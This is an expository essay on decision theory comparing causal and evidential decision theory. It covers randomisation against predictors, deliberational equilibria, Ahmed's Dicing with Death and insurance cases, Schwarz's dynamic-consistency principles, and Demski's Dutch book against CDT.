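A CDT buyer with the same coin may leave it in his pocket. He thinks the toss has no influence on the boxes, so its value to him is the average of the values of the two purchases:

U(toss) = ½U(B1) + ½U(B2)

CDT values a coin toss between the boxes at the average of their two values, which cannot exceed the higher one. A buyer who values B1 at −$0.10 and B2 at $1.40 values the toss at $0.65, so he buys B2. The toss looks as good as choosing a box only when he values both boxes equally, and even then CDT permits the toss without requiring it. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and a seller who knows he does this will leave B1 empty.

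Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that adding one cent to B1, whatever the forecast, can also break the tie. A buyer who thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box then values B1 at $0.51, B2 at $0.50 and the toss at $0.505, so he buys B1.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Some causalists reply that a rational agent revises his initial credences before he acts. In Brian Skyrms's model, the agent raises his credence that he will do whatever currently looks best, works out what this implies about the predictor, and calculates again. A buyer who starts out 80% confident of taking B1 shifts towards B2 until he reaches equilibrium at 50%. The extra cent in B1 only moves the equilibrium to about 50.3%, so deliberation restores the tie between B1 and B2.

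Arntzenius (2007) shows in *No Regrets* that such a stopping point exists under mild conditions. If there are finitely many acts and states, and small changes in the agent's credences produce only small changes in his revised credences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one set of credences that revision leaves unchanged.

Causalists disagree about what an agent should do once he reaches equilibrium. William Harper holds that he should choose each act with its equilibrium probability, having "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". James Joyce lets him pick any act that still has some probability, using any tie-breaker he likes. Arntzenius tentatively treats a "mixed decision" as only a set of credences about what one will do, because people do not have a chance device in the brain. He admits that this makes decision theory an odd enterprise, since it then evaluates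 credences about acts instead of the acts themselves. Ratificationists, who accept only ratifiable acts, can recommend tossing the coin. If the buyer is sure he will toss it and the seller has filled one box at random, B1, B2 and the toss are each worth $0.50, so he has no reason to change his mind.

These differences affect whether the seller profits. Harper's buyer gains 50 cents on average if the seller can't predict what his inner device will choose. A buyer who follows Joyce or Arntzenius can be exactly undecided and still take B1 because of a habit that the seller has noticed and he hasn't. If she predicts his choice correctly 75% of the time, he loses 25 cents on average. His credence of ½ reflects his own uncertainty about what he will do, and the seller may have better evidence about that than he does.

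Ahmed has a different complaint about equilibrium, based on Andy Egan's Psycho Button case. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and is sure that only a psychopath would press it. Pressing is worth −90 if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, while doing nothing is worth 0. In equilibrium he is 10% confident that he will press, since 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Ahmed asks how someone who is indifferent between two acts could be 90% confident of one without having given up his agency. Schwarz replies in *CDT for reflective agents* that people who face two equally good options often settle on one and become confident that they will take it. He also suggests that a process below the level of conscious reasoning makes the final choice, so that the agent has only probabilistic control over what his body does. If so, whether the buyer loses money depends on whether the seller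 can predict that process.

### How the seller can answer a coin

Oesterheld and Conitzer give the seller two main ways to deal with a buyer who randomises. One is to leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, so that he loses his whole dollar if she is right. She may not know how a coin will land, but his decision to flip it should be as predictable as any other.

The difficulty for her is that a CDT buyer may now keep his money. He bought a box in the original game because he knew that at least one was full, and he no longer knows this. Let r be his credence that both are empty, and suppose he divides the rest of his credence equally between the $3 being in B1 and its being in B2. Each box then holds the prize with probability ½(1 − r), so for either box:

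U(buy) = $1.50(1 − r) − $1 = $0.50 − $1.50r

This is negative once r is above one third. A buyer who suspects that the seller thinks he tosses a coin will therefore decline. She could still persuade him to buy by offering a larger prize. If he is 80% sure that both boxes are empty, any prize above $10 makes a box seem worth more than its price, and she will seldom have to pay the prize if his suspicion is correct.

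A ratificationist gets no advice in this version, because he would rather decline if he is sure he will toss, since both boxes are then probably empty, and would rather buy if he is sure he will decline, since both are then probably full. Arntzenius's proof that an equilibrium exists also does not cover a predictor who reacts abruptly to the agent's credences, such as a seller who empties both boxes if the agent's final credences are anything other than 0 or 1. Arntzenius thinks no such predictor could exist, because the laws of physics are probably continuous.

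The seller's other method is to watch the buyer. She fills the boxes according to her forecast as usual, but if she sees him toss a coin, she takes the money out. CDT takes this into account because the toss causes the boxes to be empty. If she never misses a toss, tossing is worth −$1 and declining is worth $0, so a CDT buyer doesn't toss. He is back in the original game, where he buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

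The seller doesn't have to be a good observer to deter a CDT buyer from tossing a coin. Suppose she has filled one box and notices a toss with probability q. Tossing then earns $0.50 − $1.50q on average, which is still $0.35 when q is 0.1. An EDT buyer would toss, but a CDT buyer would not, because tossing could at best tie with the better box even without detection, and the slightest chance of detection makes it worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting randomisation is less realistic than predicting a choice. That is plausible for a coin tossed on a table, but a buyer who randomises in his head is harder to catch, and for that case they imagine a seller who can read brain activity.

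### How predictable people are

Most people would have to randomise without a coin, so it matters how well they can do it. Rock-paper-scissors is a useful test because a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent, while a player with habits can lose more often than they win. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online bot that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost, which is about 62% of the rounds that were not draws.

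Stanley (2018), in *A Rock-Paper-Scissors AI that is too good*, tested the same bot with a script that played 6,000 random moves. The script won, drew and lost about equally often, so the bot's advantage over people seems to come from their habits. The test can also reveal cheating. A bot on another website did just as well against random moves, and Stanley found that its code used the player's move to choose its own.

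Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 52 students play 300 rounds each for money. Their program contained several simple models, each of which predicted a player's next move from a fixed number of previous moves, and it followed whichever had done best in the last few rounds. It beat more than 95% of the students. The 41 who faced the version with five models lost an average of about 37 more rounds than they won, and one student won 47 and lost 198.

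A review, *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), likewise concludes that the brain is poor at randomising. Playing against another person may help a little. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026) measured the complexity of players' sequences of moves, counting a sequence as more complex the less it repeated itself. When nine people played one another, a few sequences were more complex than any that human players had produced against a computer making random moves, but most were not, and the sample is small. Kim and colleagues also suggest that people have used dice and coins for so long because they sensed the limits of their own randomness.

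These results are strong evidence about repeated play, since the programs could learn from hundreds of a player's moves or from the records of other players. They are weaker evidence about a single sale to a stranger. But the seller only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss, and she can return to the same customers.

### Dicing with Death

In 2014 Ahmed published a case in which the agent can buy unpredictability. The man in Damascus again has to stay or ride to Aleppo, and Death is probably waiting in whichever city he chooses. A merchant offers to decide for him by tossing a coin, for a small fee. Death can foresee whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land.

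Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, let d be the fee, and let q be the man's credence that Death is in Damascus. By CDT's standard:

U(Aleppo) = 10q

U(Damascus) = 10(1 − q)

U(coin) = 5 − d

For a CDT agent, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. Any fee, however small, makes the coin worth less than 5, so the agent never buys it. An EDT agent facing a nearly perfect Death values each city at about 0 and would pay almost 5 for the coin. Ahmed considers it obviously rational to pay a small fee and concludes that CDT is false.

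Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that the man should pay. The man deliberates until he reaches an equilibrium, where he has credence ½ that he will choose each city and credence 0 that he will buy the merchant's coin. If Harper is right, the man is then a chance device himself and has no reason to pay for another. He could also randomize for free by tossing the penny he was about to hand over.

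Ahmed's case therefore needs a Death who can predict how the man will break the tie but not how the coin will land. Lu considers two explanations and rejects both. Death might have fitted a statistical model to the man's past behaviour, but nobody has a record of meeting Death in this way, so the model would have no relevant data. Or Death might simulate the man's reasoning, but the simulation would only reach the same fifty-fifty equilibrium.

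Neither argument is convincing. Rock-paper-scissors players presumably think they are choosing arbitrarily, yet simple programs predict them, in some cases with the help of other people's data. A simulation can also continue past the point where conscious reasoning stops. If a physical process breaks the tie deterministically, a sufficiently detailed copy of the man will break it the same way. As Lu points out, the man's final act will look random to him, but it may not look random to Death.

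Lu also has an argument that does not depend on how Death makes predictions. A footballer must take a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them. She has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick but leaves a small scar on her hand. If the goalkeeper watches her movements up to the last moment, she should use the gadget because it deprives him of information, and CDT agrees. But if he chooses a side when she walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would scar her without helping her score. Lu thinks Ahmed's readers want to pay the merchant because they confuse Death with the goalkeeper who keeps watching.

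The diagnosis may explain some people's intuitions, but it does not settle the dispute. If the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed, players who use the gadget score about half the time, while those who shoot without it score about 1% of the time. Calling the gadget useless assumes that this difference is irrelevant to the player's choice, which evidentialists deny. Lu concedes that causalists would do badly if Ahmed's case were possible and the man could not randomise for free, and compares this to being dealt a bad hand. That reply suits a man who has no safe option, but it suits the box buyer less well because he could have kept his dollar.

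Schwarz, in a reply that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, compares the two theories under different assumptions about Death. He supposes that a CDT agent remains undecided between the cities until something other than deliberation breaks the tie. With a perfect Death, the average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
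| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, so Ahmed's result depends on the third. Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision even there. If Death can foresee the tie-break, an undecided man is certain to die, so going straight to either city looks better to him than remaining undecided. But if he were sure that he would buy the coin, riding straight to Aleppo would look better than buying it, because he would have the same chance of survival without paying the fee. Since no state of mind is stable, Schwarz considers saying that decision theory gives no recommendation here, or adding a rule that selects the best of the unstable states, which would be the decision to toss.

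The added rule would give CDT the answer Ahmed wants and Lu rejects. Schwarz is not sure this answer is right. He imagines that a man must give up both arms to get the coin, an exchange an EDT agent might well accept. A man who was confident that he would make this exchange would think he could have the same chance of survival and keep his arms by riding to Aleppo.

### Who can use the defence

A CDT buyer is protected if he has a free source of randomness that the seller can neither predict nor detect, and a policy of using it when his options tie. If she fills at least one box, he gains at least 50 cents on average on Tuesday. He can foresee this on Monday, so he also refuses to pay 20 cents to opt out. A buyer who trusts himself to pick arbitrarily is not protected if the seller knows his habits, nor is a deterministic program whose code she can read.

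The policy is an addition to CDT, and a buyer who can't carry it out will not always see a reason to acquire the means. Suppose that on Monday, before the seller fills one of the boxes, someone offers to bind the buyer to choose by a fair coin toss on Tuesday. He expects to lose 25 cents without the toss and gain 50 cents with it, so he would pay up to 75 cents for the arrangement. If the offer comes on Tuesday instead, after the box has been filled, CDT tells him not to pay even one cent.

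## Bets offered after the choice: Ahmed's insurance cases

The box buyer could protect himself from a refund offer he knew about in advance, so the seller needed an opt-out on Monday to make the buyer's loss certain. Ahmed had already put the extra offer after the choice in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In two of his cases, an agent faces a predictor, acts, and can then bet on whether the predictor was right about her. She knows about the bet from the start, but in one case CDT still appears to lead her into a sure loss.

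### Psycho Insurance

An agent can press a button or leave it alone. If a predictor expected her to press it, pressing costs her $1. If he expected her to leave it alone, pressing pays her $1. Leaving it alone pays nothing and costs nothing. Before she learns what he predicted, a bookmaker offers her a bet that the prediction was right, which pays $0.50 if it was and costs her $1.50 if it wasn't. She is highly confident that the predictor is accurate. The stakes are those that Schwarz gives in *A dutch book against CDT?*, a commentary on the last chapter of Ahmed's book. They produce four possible plans:

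| Plan | Forecast: press | Forecast: don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, then refuse the bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, then refuse the bet | $0 | $0 |

For someone who has pressed the button, the bet works like insurance. It pays her 50 cents if the button cost her a dollar, and it costs her $1.50 if the button paid her a dollar. Either way she ends up 50 cents poorer, although she could have kept her money by doing nothing.

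She will accept the bet if her credence q that the prediction was right is above 0.75, because the bet's expected value is $0.50q − $1.50(1 − q), or $2q − $1.50. By the time she is offered the bet, her choice about the button is in the past, so under CDT she can treat it as evidence about the prediction. Whatever she chose, she is confident enough that the predictor foresaw it to accept.

An agent who reasons backwards knows all this when she decides about the button. Let p be her credence that the predictor expected her to press. Then:

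U(press) = −$0.50

U(don't press) = −$1.50p + $0.50(1 − p) = $0.50 − $2p

Pressing has the higher value when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.7, not pressing is worth −$0.90 to her, so she presses and accepts a sure loss of 50 cents. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book against CDT.

Oddly, her only reason to press the button is the bet that she expects to make if she doesn't. If she could trust herself to refuse the bet, not pressing would be worth $0 and she would have no reason to pay 50 cents to press.

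Ignoring the bet when she chooses would not protect her either; it would only change which credences lead to the loss. An agent who ignored it would value pressing at (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p dollars, and would press when p was *below* 0.5. She would then take the bet when it was offered and lose the same 50 cents.

The box seller could sell to a CDT buyer whatever his credences were, but the bookmaker needs a far-sighted customer who thinks it more likely than not that the predictor expected her to press. A customer whose credence p in that prediction is below 0.5 does not press, takes the bet and probably wins 50 cents from the bookmaker. An EDT agent does the same. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she values not pressing at 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1.50 = $0.30, and pressing at −$0.50.

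### Three places for deliberation to stop

Schwarz objects that Ahmed doesn't say when the agent's credence is supposed to be above 0.5. If it is above 0.5 at the start of deliberation, it need not stay there, and the credences that matter are the ones she can settle on. She trusts the predictor, so her credence that he expected her to press rises and falls with her credence that she will press. If she starts at 0.7 and decides against pressing, she ends up nearly certain that he foresaw this, and her p falls to almost 0.

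If there were no bet, only indecision would be stable. An agent sure of pressing would expect to lose a dollar and would rather not press, while an agent sure of not pressing would think that a dollar was hers for the taking. With the bet added, and with a predictor whom she trusts almost completely, Schwarz finds three apparent equilibria:

| State of mind | Expected result | Result of choosing otherwise |
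|---|---|---|
| Sure she will press | −$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Sure she won't press | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Exactly undecided | $0 | −$0.50 for either act |

The figures for indecision assume that the predictor can foresee how it will end. Half the time she ends up pressing and loses 50 cents, and the other half she doesn't press and gains 50 cents, with his prediction correct in both cases. If she instead went straight to one of the acts, each prediction would still count as equally likely under CDT, whichever act she chose. Not pressing would then bring −$1.50 or $0.50 with equal probability, and pressing would bring −$0.50 either way, so both acts are worth −$0.50.

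Causalists can disagree about which of these states a rational agent may end up in. Permissive CDT lets her choose any ratifiable option. Best-equilibrium CDT, which Schwarz prefers, requires her to choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility conditional on her choosing it. In Psycho Insurance, the best equilibrium is to leave the button alone and take the bet. She should settle on it whatever her initial credence, so she avoids the guaranteed loss and does exactly what an EDT agent does.

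Deliberation alone would not get her there without the extra rule. In Skyrms's model, an agent who starts at p = 0.7 sees that pressing looks better and leans further towards it, which raises p and makes pressing look better still. At p = 0.9, not pressing is worth −$1.30. She ends up sure that she will press, which is the worst of the three equilibria. Deliberation brings the man in Damascus back towards an even balance, but here any slight lean grows. The agent escapes only if she surveys all the equilibria and picks the best one. A causalist may wonder what entitles her to do that, since expected utility conditional on an act is EDT's measure whenever the states are outside her influence. Best-equilibrium CDT thus uses a causal test to decide which options are eligible, then ranks those as an evidentialist would. It still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing fails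 the causal test.

Schwarz's reply also requires that the agent's act and the forecast stay linked in her mind while she deliberates. Some philosophers deny that they should, because they think a deliberating agent should treat her available acts as evidentially independent of the past. This view is the main topic of the chapter in which Psycho Insurance appears. The best argument Ahmed finds for it is that, during deliberation, the question of what she will do is the same as the question of what she should do. On this argument, a gambling addict's past lapses give her no reason to gamble, so they should not bear on whether she will. Ahmed answers that "I will" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be unaffected by such evidence. Schwarz adds that an agent who doubts her own rationality can expect to do one thing while believing that she ought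 to do another.

Both of them reject the independence requirement, and an agent who accepted it would lose money in Psycho Insurance. If she started with a credence of 0.7, she would have to keep that credence however her deliberation went, so she would press. An evidentialist who accepted the requirement would press too, because EDT and CDT assign acts the same values when acts provide no evidence about the forecast. Once she had pressed, the act would count as evidence again, and she would take the bet and lose 50 cents.

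### What she would have believed

Permissive CDT seems to have a worse problem, because it permits any equilibrium, including the one in which the agent presses and loses. Schwarz sees this as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium version, but he also doubts that pressing is an equilibrium.

Suppose she is sure that she will press and that the predictor foresaw it. She expects to lose 50 cents, and this state is stable only if not pressing would have been worse. If she had not pressed, the forecast would have been wrong, and betting on it would have lost her $1.50. But whether she would have taken the bet depends on what she would have believed about the forecast in a situation that she is sure will not arise.

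If she had left the button alone and still trusted the predictor, she would have thought that he had expected this, and she would have bet and lost $1.50. If she had instead kept her actual belief that he expected her to press, she would have known that he was wrong, refused the bet and finished with $0. Since that is better than losing 50 cents, an agent sure of pressing would have a reason to change her mind, and permissive CDT would not let her choose to press.

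Schwarz compares this with a two-boxer who is confident that the opaque box is empty. If she had taken only that box, she might have expected to find a million in it, or she might still have been confident that it was empty. Schwarz thinks the second view is defensible, and gives an example to show that it matters which view is right. Suppose she enjoys discovering that she was wrong about something she was sure of, and values that pleasure at $2,000. If one-boxing would have made her confident of a million, the surprise of an empty box would have been worth more to her than the $1,000 she gets by taking both boxes, so two-boxing would no longer be rational by CDT's standard.

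The difficulty affects sophisticated choice in general, and game theorists' backward reasoning. An agent who works backwards usually assumes that she will be rational at every later point. But she can reach some of those points only by choosing irrationally, and she can't take for granted that someone who had done so would still reason as she does now.

Fixed beliefs would help permissive CDT, but they would also undermine the good equilibrium. Take an agent who is sure that she won't press and that the predictor foresaw this. If she pressed while keeping that belief, she would expect to collect a dollar from the button and would refuse to bet on a forecast she knew was wrong. She would finish with $1 instead of $0.50, so not pressing would be unstable too. That would leave only indecision, which is worth $0 on average, but every time it ended in pressing she would then bet and lose 50 cents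 for certain. Schwarz's defence of permissive CDT therefore undercuts his account of why best-equilibrium CDT does well, and a causalist has to choose between them.

### Newcomb Insurance

In Ahmed's other case, Newcomb Insurance, the agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem and is then offered a bet on the predictor's accuracy. Ahmed aims the case at the simplest argument for taking both boxes, which Schwarz states as the principle that an agent should not take an option if she can name another that she knows would leave her better off. This principle rules out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

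The later bet is a problem for causalists who rely on this principle. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* uses a variant with small stakes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Before she sees its contents, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

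A bet against the predictor wins $50 more than a bet on him, or loses $50 less. Suppose she takes one box and bets that he was right. If she had taken both boxes and bet that he was wrong, she would have received the same money from the boxes, won or lost the bet in the same circumstances, and been $50 richer. Likewise, if she takes both boxes and bets that he was right, she would have been $50 richer taking one box and betting that he was wrong. Yet once she has chosen and is confident that he foresaw her choice, betting on him is sensible. If the predictor is perfect, she gains $25 by betting on him and would lose $25 by betting against him.

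A CDT agent therefore makes a pair of choices that she knows is worse than an identifiable alternative. An EDT agent also does this, since she takes one box and bets on the predictor. The case does not favor EDT on this point, but it makes it harder for a causalist to use the principle as a reason to prefer CDT.

Schwarz's variant also allows her to toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee without fail whether she will toss it, but not how it will land. If he expects a toss, the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. The rows for the coin show averages over heads and tails:

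| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet he was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet he was wrong | $125 | $25 |

### When control over the whole plan is bad news

Schwarz uses the coin to distinguish two properties of a plan. A plan is choosable if it would be rational to choose it in a hypothetical problem where the options are whole plans. It is implementable if, at each choice point, it would be rational to choose what the plan specifies there. It seems natural that every choosable plan should be implementable.

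In the coin case, the only choosable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. If an agent settles on any plan without the coin, she then expects more from a different plan. For example, if she settles on taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, she is sure that the opaque box is full, and so expects $175 from taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong. If she settles on the toss, she thinks the two predictions equally likely, so her plan is worth $75 on average, and no other plan in the table is worth more.

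Now suppose she has to make the two choices separately. She expects to bet on the predictor after either of the plain acts, because she will think he foresaw it. If she is sure she will take one box, she expects $125 from doing so, $25 from taking both, and no more than $125 from tossing, so taking one box is an equilibrium. Taking both boxes and tossing are also equilibria, worth $25 and $75 respectively. Best-equilibrium CDT tells her to take one box, and she gives up nothing by doing so because the transparent box is empty. She earns $50 more on average than she would if she could choose the whole plan at once, and she is not permitted to carry out the plan she would have chosen.

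Extra control normally can't leave an agent worse off, and it doesn't here if the contents of the opaque box are held fixed. The agent can toss a coin and bet against the predictor, or take one box and bet on him. Both options are worth $125 when the box is full, but when it is empty, the first averages $25 and the second loses $75. However, an agent who controls both choices can't rationally intend to take one box, and the predictor knows this, so she faces an empty box half the time. An agent who chooses in stages can form that intention and finds the box full. Schwarz concludes that she should not bind her later choice even if she could, whereas the box buyer had good reason to want that power on the day before the sale.

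Causalists usually explain the wealth of one-boxers in the same way, by saying that the predictor gave them better options. Here the predictor favours some followers of CDT over others. But this explanation depends on the equilibrium behind it, which in turn depends on the question left open in Psycho Insurance. If an agent who took both boxes would still have believed that the predictor expected her to take one, she would have bet against him and finished with $175. One-boxing and two-boxing would then both be unstable even when she chose in stages, and she would be left with the toss, as she is when she chooses a whole plan.

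Suppose the agent in Psycho Insurance chooses between whole plans, and the predictor can foresee how indecision ends. Schwarz finds that the only equilibrium under CDT is then to be undecided between the two plans that end with the bet, even though both are dominated. Whatever the forecast, pressing and betting does 50 cents worse than doing nothing, and not pressing but betting does 50 cents worse than pressing and refusing. In this equilibrium she is sure that she will bet, and she does bet when the offer arrives, so her planning and her later conduct agree about betting.

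They agree less well if he can foresee only that she will be undecided. If she plans ahead, she will be undecided about pressing but certain to refuse the bet, whereas if she chooses in stages, she can decide not to press and then accept the bet. Schwarz isn't troubled by this. He thinks it would be a serious fault for CDT to rank one plan best and then recommend departing from it halfway through, but CDT never implies that the best plan includes refusing the bet.

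### Four principles of dynamic consistency

Whether CDT is dynamically consistent depends on what a critic means by the term. Schwarz distinguishes four principles of dynamic consistency for agents with stable desires who learn nothing new about the world between choices.

| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| DC1: a choosable plan is implementable | Holds, apart from some unusual cases | Fails |
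| DC2: if a plan has the highest expected utility, so does each of its acts when its turn comes | Fails | Fails |
| DC3: after the agent has carried out part of a choosable plan, the rest is still choosable | Holds | Fails |
| DC4: like DC2, but with every expected utility calculated conditional on her following the plan | Holds under two assumptions | Holds under two assumptions |

The coin case is the counterexample to DC1. Permissive CDT avoids this counterexample because tossing and then betting against the predictor is one of the equilibria when the agent chooses in stages. She may therefore carry out the plan even though a better equilibrium exists.

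DC2 is too strong for any causalist. Sometimes a plan has the highest expected utility only because the agent believes she won't follow it. For example, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor looks best to someone who expects to take one box. After she has taken both, she no longer expects to take one, and the bet looks bad.

DC3 is the most popular version in the literature. Permissive CDT satisfies it for a simple reason. If a plan does at least as well as every alternative, conditional on her choosing it, then it does at least as well as the alternatives that begin in the same way, and those are the only ones left after the first step. Best-equilibrium CDT breaks it, because taking a step can remove an option that had been making a better outcome unstable. Schwarz's example has two buttons, which the agent can press or leave alone in turn, and a predictor whom she believes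 to be infallible:

| Plan | Forecast: press only the first | Any other forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

At the start, she can't settle on pressing only the first button, because she would then expect the predictor to have foreseen it and would prefer to press neither, which would be worth $15. The only stable plan is to press both, which is worth $10. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes stable, and it is worth $12. Under best-equilibrium CDT, she must not now press the second button, even though the only plan she could have chosen at the start included pressing it.

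Schwarz doubts that DC3 deserves its popularity. DC3 concerns whether the agent should keep her attitude to a plan while she carries it out, even if carrying it out is irrational. He thinks DC1 is the important principle, and he uses DC4 to defend the claim that permissive CDT satisfies it.

That proof assesses the first act on its own, so it requires an assumption about what she would do after departing from the plan. Schwarz assumes that she is never uncertain about this. He also assumes that if she is certain that she will follow the plan, then supposing that she takes its first step leaves her certain that she would complete it. The assumption about departures often holds, because an agent who knows that she will be rational later can usually work out what she would choose. It fails only when a later choice would leave her with two choosable options and she doesn't know which she would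 take. An act could then have a higher expected utility than it would if she knew which option she would take, whichever it was. Schwarz calls such cases bizarre and leaves them unresolved.

In all other cases, he can show that permissive CDT satisfies DC1 if the assumption about completing the plan holds. Best-equilibrium CDT violates DC1 only where control over the whole plan is a sign of worse options, as in the coin case. The results for permissive CDT may be less secure than they look, because Gallow describes a case with three boxes and a fee for switching in which it appears to violate both DC3 and DC4.

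## Bets offered before and during the choice: Demski's argument

Ahmed's bookmaker needs a specially designed problem. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more general argument. He argues that if an agent's causal and conditional expected values for an act differ, and the agent thinks it might perform the act, a bookmaker can add two bets to the problem and profit for certain. In this argument, "CDT" covers any theory that values an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, whether or not the theory bases that on physical causes.

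The argument began in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski, 2018), which describes a coin-matching game where the side the agent shows always pays 0, although the other side would have paid 1. A CDT agent comes to expect ½ from each side, and a long run of zeros does not change this. If it is offered ¼ for not playing, it still plays, while an EDT agent takes the ¼. Demski proposed that a learning agent's expectations should contain no errors that someone could systematically correct, and guessed that a pair of bets could turn the CDT agent's error into a sure loss.

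### The contract and the buy-back

Let U(A) be the causal expected value of act A, V(A) its conditional expected value, and X what the agent actually receives from the original decision. In the revised 2020 version of the argument, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract shortly before the decision, which is void unless the agent does A. The contract pays U(A) − X if U(A) is greater than V(A), and X − U(A) if U(A) is smaller. U(A) is a number fixed in the contract at the time of sale.

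Before the decision, the agent treats A as an uncertain event, and it expects X to average V(A) if that event happens. The contract is therefore worth:

P(A) × |U(A) − V(A)|

The bookmaker charges less than this, so the agent buys. At the moment of decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for half the price. The agent must answer as part of the same choice, so it can now do each original act with or without the sale. Under CDT, the agent expects X to average U(A) if it does A, so the contract is then worth U(A) − U(A), which is zero. If it does something else, the contract is void. Selling therefore looks better whichever act the agent prefers, so it sells and loses half of what it paid.

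The bookmaker must make the second offer during the choice. CDT is a rule for choosing and doesn't change the agent's beliefs about its past or future acts. If the second offer came after the act, the agent would again value the contract by its conditional expectations and might keep it.

Demski also assumes that the agent assigns A a probability above zero just before deciding, and that the bets do not change that probability or the original payoffs. The bookmaker needs to know only U(A), V(A) and P(A), which the agent also knows, so the profit does not come from inside information.

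### Two bets on a box

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer provides a case with money. Suppose he has deliberated to equilibrium, is sure he will buy one of the boxes and gives each a probability of ½. Buying B1 then has a causal expected value of $0.50 and a conditional expected value of −$0.25. The bookmaker's contract on B1 pays $0.50 minus whatever he makes on the box:

| If he buys B1 | Box empty | Box full |
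|---|---|---|
| Result from the box | −$1 | $2 |
| Payment from the contract | $1.50 | −$1.50 |
| Both together | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Before choosing, he thinks there is a 0.75 probability that B1 will be empty if he takes it. If he does take it, the contract is worth 0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50 = $0.75 on average. He has a ½ probability of taking B1, so the contract is worth 37.5 cents to him, and he buys it for 20 cents.

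When he chooses a box, the bookmaker offers him 10 cents for the contract. Under CDT each box now has a ½ probability of being full, so the contract's possible $1.50 gain and possible $1.50 loss cancel out in expectation. Either box is worth $0.50 to him if he keeps the contract and $0.60 if he sells it. He sells, and ends up 10 cents poorer than if he had taken the same box and refused both bets. If he had taken B1 and kept the contract, he would have made a guaranteed profit of 30 cents after paying for the contract.

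One objection is that the contract changes the decision problem. Schwarz points out that an ordinary Dutch book requires credences that stay the same when the agent buys or sells the bets. A contract on B1 might make the buyer more likely to choose B1, and then the bookmaker's calculations would be wrong. Demski answers by making the bets too small to affect the choice. This works when one act is clearly better than the others, but Demski concedes that it may fail when two acts are exactly tied, as they are for the box buyer.

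In this example, though, he sells however his credences change. Taking B1 and keeping the contract is worth exactly $0.50, because the contract removes all the risk. The values of taking B1 and selling, and of taking B2 and selling, always add up to at least $1.20, so at least one of these options is worth $0.60 or more. The objection is stronger against the claim that a bookmaker can exploit every gap, since other problems may lack this structure.

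### What the revision fixed, and what it left out

The 2019 version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, puts the bets in a different order. A CDT agent in Death in Damascus thinks he has a ½ chance of survival in either city. As part of his choice of city, he can pay 1 unit of utility for a bet that pays 3 if he survives. Under CDT this is worth ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it. Once he has chosen, he expects to die. The bookmaker then offers him 0.5 units in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if he survives, and he accepts. The payments of 3 cancel, so he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

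Demski presented this as a short note and asked in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* which assumptions a general theorem would need. Alex Appel had already found a difficulty. Suppose an agent must go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. It will almost certainly go left unless a cosmic ray strikes its circuits, and a strike would lower its payoff by another 1,000. Going right has a causal value of about −10 but a conditional value of about −1,010, because an agent that goes right has almost certainly been struck.

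To exploit this gap with the 2019 bets, the bookmaker has to make the agent willing to go right. Appel considers a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being struck. Going right with the bet is worth about 1, which makes it the best option. But once the agent has a good reason to go right, doing so is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray, and the gap disappears. Appel concludes that the bets work against CDT in Death in Damascus but not in every case where the two expectations differ.

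The revised contract avoids this problem because its value under CDT is zero whichever way the agent goes, so it gives the agent no new reason to go right. The revision also replaces a single example with a formula for any act with a gap and a positive probability.

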